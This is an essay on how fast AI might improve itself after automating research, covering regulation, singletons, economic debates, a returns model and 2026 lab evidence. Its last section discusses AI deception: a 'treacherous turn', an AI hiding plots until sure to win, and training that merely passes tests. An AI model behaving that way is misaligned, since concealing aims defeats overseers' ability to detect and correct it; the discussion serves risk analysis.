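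He had less to offer on countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that there would be fewer dictatorships by then and that democracies would cooperate better. Failing that, he thought the democracies, being richer, might build a safe AI first. This fallback replaces regulation with the single prepared project, now run by a government racing against others.

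Some members asked how regulators could check an AI that another AI had designed. Hibbard said that nobody could follow such a machine's thoughts in detail, but that people could predict it would try to satisfy its values. He would trust a safe AI to design others, with an independently designed safe AI checking the work. This plan depends heavily on the first approval, because if the regulators wrongly pass one system, its successors may all inherit the fault.

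### Could an inspector recognise a safe AI?

Yudkowsky had already argued against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected any committee to enforce whatever sounded plausible, such as unbreakable laws like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. He thought such rules would fail, because an AI that no longer wants to be Friendly is already a lost cause. Even with the right theory, an inspector could check whether a program had certain features but not whether its builders understood what those features were for. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code, which programmers who did not understand the idea would follow only superficially. He argued that a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board.

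That last step is too quick. A board that knows less than the researchers may still do some good, because it has less to gain from a favourable answer. Hibbard worried about capable institutions cutting corners, which an ordinary inspector can often catch.

Hibbard's own proposal, though, illustrates what Yudkowsky feared. He wanted regulators to require that AIs learn from human happiness, which machines would recognise in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky (2008) objected in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that a superintelligence trained on an earlier version of this idea might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, which could satisfy what it had learned as well as happy people would. Hibbard thought the criticism misrepresented how such learning works, and by 2004 he had revised the design so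 that people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness. If a government had made the 2001 version compulsory, every law-abiding project would have had to use a design that its author soon replaced.

Regulators could avoid much of this by controlling speed instead of goals. An inspector can test the improvements counter by feeding the system 50,000 changes and checking whether it stops. Yudkowsky did not propose making the counter a legal requirement, but it meets his objection about verification much better than a rule about values does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a slow "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs while several countries supervise. This is in effect a controlled ascent in which governments decide when the AI may continue.

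Regulators can spend months examining the 50,000 improvements if the law already requires the AI to stop, but if it only requires a report, they may receive it after the takeoff. Hibbard was relaxed about this because he thought regulation would be counterproductive before a project made a breakthrough, and that there would then be years to write the rules, though he granted that in a fast takeoff regulation would come too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. Waiting for the breakthrough, as Hibbard recommended, is safe only if the breakthrough is obvious and slow to take effect.

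Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagree as sharply about secrecy as about regulation. Hibbard expected whistleblowers to reveal any hidden project in an open society, and found it hard to imagine a safe Singularity created in secret. Yudkowsky feared that publicity would cause a panic. A slow takeoff favours Hibbard's position, because a project is harder to keep secret for ten years than for a few days, and because the public has time to respond more usefully than by panicking.

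### One agency at the top

Several of these plans would lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. Yudkowsky's prepared project was likely to produce a singleton, because he expected a Friendly AI to become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system, which would leave people alone until they tried to harm someone else.

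Bostrom's examples of a singleton, however, include a democratic world republic and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, so a singleton need not be a machine or a dictatorship. Brown's equals could therefore form a singleton without giving any one of them unlimited power, if they agreed on common rules and could enforce them. Regulators could also form one, if a treaty grew into a world authority.

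Bostrom grouped all singletons together because they can solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. They can end arms races and stop competition from pushing the world's population towards ways of life that nobody wants. The main disadvantage is that if the singleton is bad, the whole world suffers. When a country is badly run, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of these remedies is available under a bad singleton, which might also last forever if it could detect and suppress every challenge.

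Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and the speed of the transition affects how. A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could give one group a decisive lead, which it would use to stop everyone else from catching up. A singleton could also form through gradual agreement, perhaps after a disaster, as with the founding of the League of Nations and the United Nations. Agreement takes decades, but Bostrom noted that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by a winner. In a hard takeoff, a singleton can form only through one group's breakthrough, unless people have finished the political work beforehand.

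### How many people have to cooperate

In his 2008 chapter Yudkowsky sorted strategies by the amount of cooperation they need. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as voters or countries, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. Which one can work depends on what a single AI is able to do:

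| What a single AI can do | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from the rest. | Most builders must make their AIs Friendly (majoritarian). |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of others. | Someone must build one Friendly AI, with room for mistakes along the way (easy and local). |
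| The first AI to pass some threshold decides the outcome for everyone. | The first one must be Friendly (difficult but local). |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more. | Every AI must be Friendly (unanimous, and in practice hopeless). |

Brown's community belongs in the first row, as does Hibbard's regulation once AIs are in general use. The prepared project belongs in the third. The rows are about power, but speed strongly affects which one is true. An AI that goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week will probably face no others of similar strength, and the first row requires a majority of such AIs.

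Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were the most likely outcome and planned for the third row. To people who were less sure, he argued that a plan for slow AIs fails catastrophically if one of them jumps ahead, while technical work on making the first AI Friendly is still useful if no jump comes, because everyone can then copy it. He also considered majoritarian strategies slow and expensive, and thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about a global political change.

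This is convincing about technical research, but not about everything else the prepared project involved. Secrecy and opposition to regulation make a majoritarian strategy harder, so they do leave people worse off if the takeoff is slow. His institute later softened its position. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) still thought a takeoff might happen too fast for policy-makers to respond and that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce. But they listed methods of international cooperation among the topics worth studying, because the winner of an arms race might be whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed.

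Yudkowsky had given up on the local strategy by the time he called for a worldwide ban. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he writes that the ban must be effective everywhere, since a superintelligence in Iceland could kill people in any other country. In 2008 he had written that halting a technology tends to require everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible. He now thinks a majority could force the rest to comply. The great powers would agree to the ban and warn that they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

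Changes in hardware have made a ban less hopeless than it looked in 2001. At that time Yudkowsky expected computers to improve until a lone hacker in a basement could build an AI, which no treaty could have prevented. The most capable systems now need very large numbers of expensive, specialised chips, and his treaty would gather these into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Hibbard argued in 2003 that outlaws would struggle to hide large computers. The ban depends on that being true and on dangerous AI continuing to need computers that large.

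## What would make a takeoff fast

A 100-hour takeoff is a danger only if it is possible. Vinge cited a computer worm and the Stone Age as evidence that it is, and Brown's range for the speed of a self-improving AI covered twelve orders of magnitude. Economists and forecasters have since asked more precisely whether the next improvement comes sooner when a machine gets better at research, or is so much harder that it comes later.

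### Hanson against the runaway

Robin Hanson raised this in a discussion of Vinge's concept that he organised in 1998. He thought that people who expected a runaway were picturing a single engineer repeatedly making itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer finishes it sooner each time, and infinitely many steps fit into a finite period, as in Chalmers' speed explosion. If the first step takes a week, the whole series takes 101 weeks.

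Hanson thought the task gets harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers get faster at a job, but their gains shrink over time. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, which Hanson explained by saying that their design tasks had become harder too. In the example, if each 1% improvement is also 1% harder than the last, every step takes a week and intelligence doubles every 70 weeks. If each step is 2% harder, progress slows down.

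He also argued that a mind that thinks faster or better makes some kinds of production cheaper. That gives the economy a one-time jump in output, but not a higher growth rate afterwards.

Hal Finney and colleagues discussed this on the Extropians list. Hanson pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster in the past century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might have been too weak to matter yet. He said their total power would exceed that of all human brains in a few decades, and if programs could by then reason as well as people, the world's ability to solve problems might grow as fast as its computing power. Hanson answered that this ability would still double only about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for what Vinge had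 in mind. But he got that figure by assuming that computing power would keep growing at its 1998 rate after computers had taken over most of the thinking, including how to build computers, and anyone who believes in a runaway would reject that assumption.

Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his view of the timing, but Vinge gave him a ranked list of scenarios instead. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle", complaining that Vinge would not elaborate on his dramatic opinions about speed. Two other contributors made objections that have lasted better than this exchange. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote that a human-level mind running at enormous speed would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. Alexander Chislenko thought that more memory and faster processors, without better designs, would produce only "a lot of very fast insects".

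### One project or a whole economy

Hanson argued the point with Yudkowsky at greater length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. He asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another and expects to outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson saw little reason to believe such a claim, because tools that help make other tools are everywhere in an economy. Each improves a little at a time, and firms sell them to one another, so the gains spread.

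Robin Hanson pointed to the laboratory that the engineer Douglas Engelbart set up in the 1960s, whose staff built computer tools partly to make themselves better at building tools. They invented the mouse and did much of the early work on hypertext, but they did not come to dominate the computer industry, let alone the world. Yudkowsky replied that this process barely fed back on itself, because a better mouse helps an engineer work but does not improve the engineer's brain. He argued that an AI rewriting its own program would be improving the system that makes the improvements.

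Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. As long as each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, any reaction died out. When the physicists raised the average to 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. He thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, with little happening below it. He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet humans have achieved vastly more, so a modest change in design can apparently have enormous effects.

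This dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge stock of knowledge and particular skills that nobody can acquire quickly. Yudkowsky thought it depended more on a few deep insights into how a mind should work, which a single project could have before anyone else. He also expected AIs of different designs to have trouble sharing what they had learned, which would keep a leader's gains from spreading.

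Hanson expected growth to speed up sharply across the whole economy. By his figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging and about every 1,000 years under farming, and it has doubled about every 15 years since the industrial revolution. Another jump of that size would produce the acceleration he expected.

Language models have only partly matched what Yudkowsky and Hanson each expected. They use one fairly simple learning method for almost everything, much as Yudkowsky would have expected, but the method works only with a huge amount of human text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. A handful of large companies lead the field, rather than Yudkowsky's single project or Hanson's whole economy. These companies buy similar chips and learn from one another's methods, but they keep their best models to themselves for a time.

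### Bostrom's ratio and Christiano's test

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom wrote the problem as a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. Beyond it, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. Thorstad describes a curve of Bostrom's that reaches infinity after 18 months. This curve follows if people's own effort stays constant, the AI adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

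The formula is closer to a definition than a law, because nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. They can only infer it from how much effort people spent and how much progress they made. The formula does help show where people disagree, though. Nearly everyone agrees that optimisation power would rise sharply after the crossover, but they disagree about recalcitrance. Hanson expected it to rise as well, while Yudkowsky did not expect it to rise nearly enough to matter.

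In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano gave an observable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that grows by 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history.

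He expected a slow takeoff because somebody will usually build a slightly worse AI before the one that changes everything, and that earlier AI will already be very valuable. He also responded to the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so it could leave a large improvement in that ability unmade for a long time, whereas AI developers are looking for useful abilities and will tend to develop each one as soon as they can.

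The test's weakness is that output is a slow indicator. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a company could keep its best system for its own research and sell very little of it. Growth figures might then look ordinary until late in the takeoff.

### A feedback model

A simple model can represent the question about returns. Suppose that A = R^r, where A is the level of AI software, meaning how much a given computer can do with it, and R is the total research put into that software so far. The number r measures the returns to research, since each time R doubles, A doubles r times.

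If the AI does the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of the software requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling did, but the AI does that research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

At r = 2, for example, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.7 it needs 2.69 times as much research at twice the speed and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, come out like this:

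| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | about 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | about 75 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14½ years | about 640 months |

Hanson's 1998 objection amounts to a claim that r is below 1. Progress then continues but keeps slowing, and the takeoff takes half a century. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's reactor. At r = 2, the infinite series of doublings would finish after 41 months, though software would reach some limit before then.

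A small change in r greatly changes the total time, which is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes three months instead of twelve, ten doublings at r = 1.2 take 19 months. The model also doesn't determine how many doublings separate a human-level researcher from a superintelligence. Ten is a convenient assumption, but the true number could be three or thirty.

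### Computers, experiments and factories

The model's assumption that an AI twice as good does research twice as fast is generous. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need large numbers of chips, and the supply of chips is more or less fixed in the short run. A project might take ten months, with nine spent on thinking and programming and one on waiting for computers. If AI makes the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project takes about 33 days, which is roughly nine times faster overall. However good the AI gets, the project will still take at least a month unless the AI finds a way to learn the same thing from smaller experiments.

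Suppose that in the model, doubling the software raises the pace of research by only 41% instead of 100%. At r = 2, the doublings no longer get shorter. Each takes 12 months, so ten take 10 years. At r = 1.2, each takes 26% longer than the last, and ten take 35 years. So a value of r that would otherwise imply explosive growth can produce a slow takeoff if limited computing power holds research back enough.

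Training adds a further delay, because a leading model takes weeks or months to train and some improvements require developers to start again. In 2025 Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued that this would slow a software-driven intelligence explosion without preventing it, since better software also shortens training. If a training run takes 90 days, five doublings in efficiency would cut the time for a run of the same quality to less than three days.

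Physical production is slower still. New chips need factories, power stations and mines, and the robots that might speed up construction would have to be built first. These constraints limit how far software alone can go, but they don't always imply a slow takeoff, because the supply of chips has been growing every year without superintelligence. Even with mildly diminishing returns, software could improve faster and faster if it had more and more chips to run on.

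### What r might be

In 2025, Forethought published the most thorough attempts to estimate all this. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared software improvements in several areas of AI with the growth in research effort, and concluded that r could well be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then ran simulations in which r started between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and fell as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

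That starting range includes both a takeoff of months and no explosion at all. A later forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found the same problem in estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates for each field fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, and the data on research inputs and results are poor. Better analysis of the same records is unlikely to help much. As the title suggests, the question needs experiments that test what happens to research when it has more labour but no more computers.

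The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides takeoff into three stages. AI first automates coding. It then develops research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher and no longer needs people. After that it improves itself. The forecasters expect better coding to matter less over time, because even a project with unlimited programmers has limited computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so they think it will be the main source of any intelligence explosion.

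That depends on whether the AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is the r = 1 threshold again, applied to judgement instead of to software in general. In their simulations, the last stage could take a few months or stall until more computers arrived. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised the model's estimates somewhat to allow for things it omitted, such as automated chip production. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

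The forecasters wrote that many of their model's inputs were intuitive guesses and that they trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. Even the dates are uncertain. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an alternative model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It found that changing a single input to the forecasters' model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether the length of task an AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and METR doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely.

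Forecasts of automated coding have shifted accordingly. In December 2025 Lifland's median was 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. By August the group wanted a better basis for its forecasts than task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which the group preferred, based on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

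### Inside the laboratories

Until 2026 almost all of this was extrapolation, since AI was doing very little AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the people. The report cautioned that progress probably would not keep pace with these figures. As agents take over more work, the tasks they are worst at fill more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

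OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026 as a sequel to the paper of the same title, estimated that the company's agents now completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

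Some of the increase may not be due to better agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). As people learn which tasks an agent does well, they will give it more of them, and its success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same.

Taste, which the AI Futures Project considers decisive, was still mostly human. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Those who handle pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, Infobae reports that they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights,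 and another said that the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still gave people all the credit. This is only a handful of recollections, but this kind of evidence is worth watching.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team with agents and 70% of its computing power does as much research as it would with full computing power and no agents, and if research output is proportional to computing power, then agents make research roughly 1.4 times as fast, which is valuable but far from a runaway takeoff. The speedup is smaller if extra computing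 power brings diminishing returns.

The same article has a more direct measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and OpenAI keeps an internal version. On OpenAI's version, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. So agent work increased many times over, while measured progress was only about 17% faster. The true acceleration could be larger, because the two periods overlap and the two versions may not match exactly.

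### METR's visit to Anthropic

The figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, look much more dramatic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their conclusions on 5 November 2026. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

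The AI Futures Project converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expected an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also stressed that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computers, which AI labour does not multiply.

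Faster research becomes an explosion only if the pace keeps rising, which in the feedback model happens when r is above 1. Research by AI that is 1.7 times as fast is compatible with r above or below 1. Hanson would expect a one-time jump, and the record of Anthropic's public models alone could be read that way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that those models are consistent with a single step up, at the model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged trend. He argues that this reading fails once one adds the unreleased models that METR saw, which show the pace still increasing. His inference is fair, but it relies on a small number of recent points.

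It also relies on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Few omissions could matter more to an argument about takeoff speed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say by how much. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much".

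In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that the alarming forecasts rest on the wrong kind of data. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messy. He compared the forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI use inside their own companies. Agents there could reliably complete only much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied. Between June and October, the length of the tasks they could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected.

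Naam's objection is strong against forecasts based on task length, which the AI Futures Project had already begun to move away from. It is weaker against METR's report, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. But his general point still applies to the report, because METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. An AI can start improving twice as fast on those tests without improving twice as fast at research.

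OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI tracks how well its models predict unseen text, and they improved much faster on this measure in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computers and only partly to automation, a very different split from METR's 80% at Anthropic. But Pachocki also warned that AI might produce many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He based this on OpenAI's experience in mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after one upgrade they began answering long-standing questions one after another.

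If deep learning research works like that, averages over the past year will not predict its progress, and Hanson's view that difficulty rises steadily will look wrong for at least a while. But a mathematical proof needs no experiment, whereas an AI with a good idea about pretraining still has to train a model to find out whether the idea works.

Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has changed his expectations more than most. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on thezvi, that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, the best-known one, requires world output to double over four years first. If anything like his prediction happened, there would be no time for that, and the takeoff would count as fast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully replace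 AI researchers in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

### Back to 100 hours

Even at r = 2, the first doubling would have to take about 30 hours for ten to fit into Vinge's 100 hours. Nothing in the evidence from OpenAI or Anthropic is close to that. METR's highest plausible figure, three times the earlier pace, would shorten a 12-month doubling to 4 months.

The model does allow for a final 100 hours. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r = 2, the last 100 hours before the curve goes to infinity begin after the sixteenth doubling, when the software is almost 100,000 times better than at the start. But more than three years of accelerating progress come first, and r has to stay at 2 throughout, with no limits and no shortage of computers. Davidson and Houlden instead assumed that returns fall as software improves.

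The part of Vinge's fear that remains is that an innocent experiment could set off a very fast takeoff. All of these estimates describe the present way of building AI, which needs long training runs and vast amounts of data. Someone might discover a method so much more efficient that existing data centres had far more computing power than it needed, and the records of past progress would then be no guide. Nobody can rule this out, but it would require a kind of discovery that nobody has yet made, whereas the faster forecasts of 2026 require only that the trend METR measured continues. Those forecasts imply that the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would take something like a year, roughly 88 times as long as Vinge allowed.

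## How speed affects warning, correction and response

If superintelligence follows fully automated AI research by about a year, as the faster forecasts of 2026 imply, people will have that year to find out what is going wrong and put it right. Vinge valued this kind of time but said little about how anyone would use it. Later writers expect AI systems to fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones, and they want enough time in between for people to learn. Their argument has four premises:

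1. Weaker systems fail first, in ways that people can see.
2. The lessons of those failures carry over to stronger systems.
3. Institutions can act on the lessons before the stronger systems arrive.
4. Institutions choose to act.

Speed directly affects only whether institutions can act in time. If weak AI systems hid their faults, or had different faults from strong ones, a slow takeoff would only prolong a false sense of safety.

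### A response that takes ninety days

Suppose that 90 days pass between an AI doing something dangerous and people having a working remedy. How much AI has changed by then depends on the speed of the takeoff:

| Speed of takeoff | After 90 days |
|---|---|
| Capability doubles every year | AI is 19% more capable than the system that failed. |
| Capability doubles every month | AI is eight times as capable. |
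| The whole takeoff lasts 100 hours | The takeoff ended almost 86 days ago. |

If a failure takes three months to fix and capability doubles every year, people apply the fix to a system much like the one that failed. If capability doubles every month, the system is eight times as capable by then, and what people learned from the failure is less likely to apply. In a 100-hour takeoff, only what people prepared beforehand makes any difference.

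Up to a point, a faster response has the same effect as a slower takeoff. If capability doubles every month but people respond in 9 days instead of 90, AI will be only 23% more capable when the remedy is in place. That is nearly as good as keeping the 90-day response and slowing the takeoff to one doubling a year, and it may be easier to achieve. But nine days would still be far too long in Vinge's 100-hour takeoff.

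These figures depend on the assumption that danger grows smoothly with capability. If an AI is only 10% below the skill level it needs to escape its owners' control, a 19% rise is more than enough to reach it.

### Reasons for wanting more time

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared what people could do at each speed. In a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, they could try several approaches in turn, train new experts and negotiate treaties. They would find better solutions over time, making most of their earlier preparations obsolete. A moderate takeoff of months or years would leave too little time to build new political or security systems, but people could still use existing ones. In a fast takeoff, it could be too late before anyone noticed anything unusual. A one-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's standard, so the institutions that exist when it starts would matter more than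 any designed during it.

Christiano's 2018 essay is mostly about the speed of takeoff rather than its danger, but it supports the idea that warnings will come first. He expected a gap of years between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI. The most dangerous systems would therefore arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people would probably be alarmed.

OpenAI made this into a strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which states that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". The company planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so that nobody would have to get everything right at the first attempt. While the stakes were still fairly low, people could get used to the benefits and drawbacks, and governments could write regulations. A later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, repeats that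 OpenAI cannot predict every problem from theory and has to test its systems in the real world.

OpenAI thought that even a transition that began slowly would probably end quickly, and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, first published the 2023 statement, it also said that many at the company thought AI would be safest if it came soon and then took off slowly.

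The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a company would keep such promises. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. OpenAI similarly said it would significantly change its plans for releasing models if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but the company itself would judge when that had happened.

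Kokotajlo's group has since proposed a much longer delay in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, write that he wants about a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The transparency may matter as much as the extra time, because outsiders can't learn from failures they never hear about.

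### Would the lessons carry over?

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated this with Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others in written conversations. He agreed that weaker systems would come first but doubted that people would learn much from them. He returned to his example of the first nuclear reactor and pointed out that a reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction had existed only an hour before it.

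His main worry was concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has good reason to behave well, because people would probably catch it if it didn't, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. The second may be only slightly more capable than the first and may follow it within hours, yet behave in the opposite way. People who studied the weaker AI would have concluded that AIs like it are safe.

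Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI would plot openly for a time before it realised that it ought to hide its plans. People might then train it to stop, or it might notice that visible plans got it into trouble. Either way, the open plotting would disappear, and he expected people to conclude that their latest fix had worked. Meanwhile, the AI would wait to act until it was almost certain to win.

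Bostrom had described much the same danger in 2014 and called it a "treacherous turn". He imagined years in which AI became safer as it improved, with better software leading to fewer accidents in self-driving cars, for example. People would reasonably conclude that more intelligent systems are safer, and would still believe it when a system became intelligent enough to gain by deceiving them. This partly weakens his case for a slow takeoff, since a longer run of good results would make people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

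Yudkowsky also did not think careful testing would solve the problem. Researchers could train an AI to behave on easy tasks, where they can spot any plotting, and then check it on harder ones. If it failed, they would try other training methods until one passed. But they would have chosen that method because it passed those tests, and it might still fail on tasks hard enough for a failure to be fatal.

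Ngo thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in a theory of intelligence that had no record of surprising predictions. Ngo took seriously a future in which AI brings a century of change in a decade before it can take over. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, commented that human intelligence had stayed roughly level for at least ten thousand generations, which suggested to him that progress beyond it might not be so steep. Yudkowsky allowed that the run-up to the final explosion could take months or even a couple of years, so even on his view there would be some time to learn.

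His argument also requires the AI to judge its own abilities accurately. An AI that is 95% successful at hiding may believe it is completely successful, act too early and get caught. A slow takeoff would produce more AIs at this stage and give each of them longer to make the mistake. But this helps only if people watch closely enough to catch them and treat a failed attempt as evidence about the attempts they did not see.

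### The lesson of the pandemic

Yudkowsky also expected governments to respond badly, as he thought they had to COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, when the official tests were faulty, American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own. He expected governments in other crises to do the wrong thing too, in some specific way that nobody could have predicted. By his figure the virus had killed 600,000 Americans, yet he saw nobody in Congress treating it as a warning to prepare for a worse pandemic. He thought it more likely than not that any given government would prepare for advanced AI no better than it had prepared for pandemics before 2020.

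Ngo drew a different lesson. Many countries had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, so he suggested that governments might also be willing to restrict a new technology at enormous expense because of a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns, but replied that governments that cautious would have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Ngo later said that there had been a ban that didn't last.

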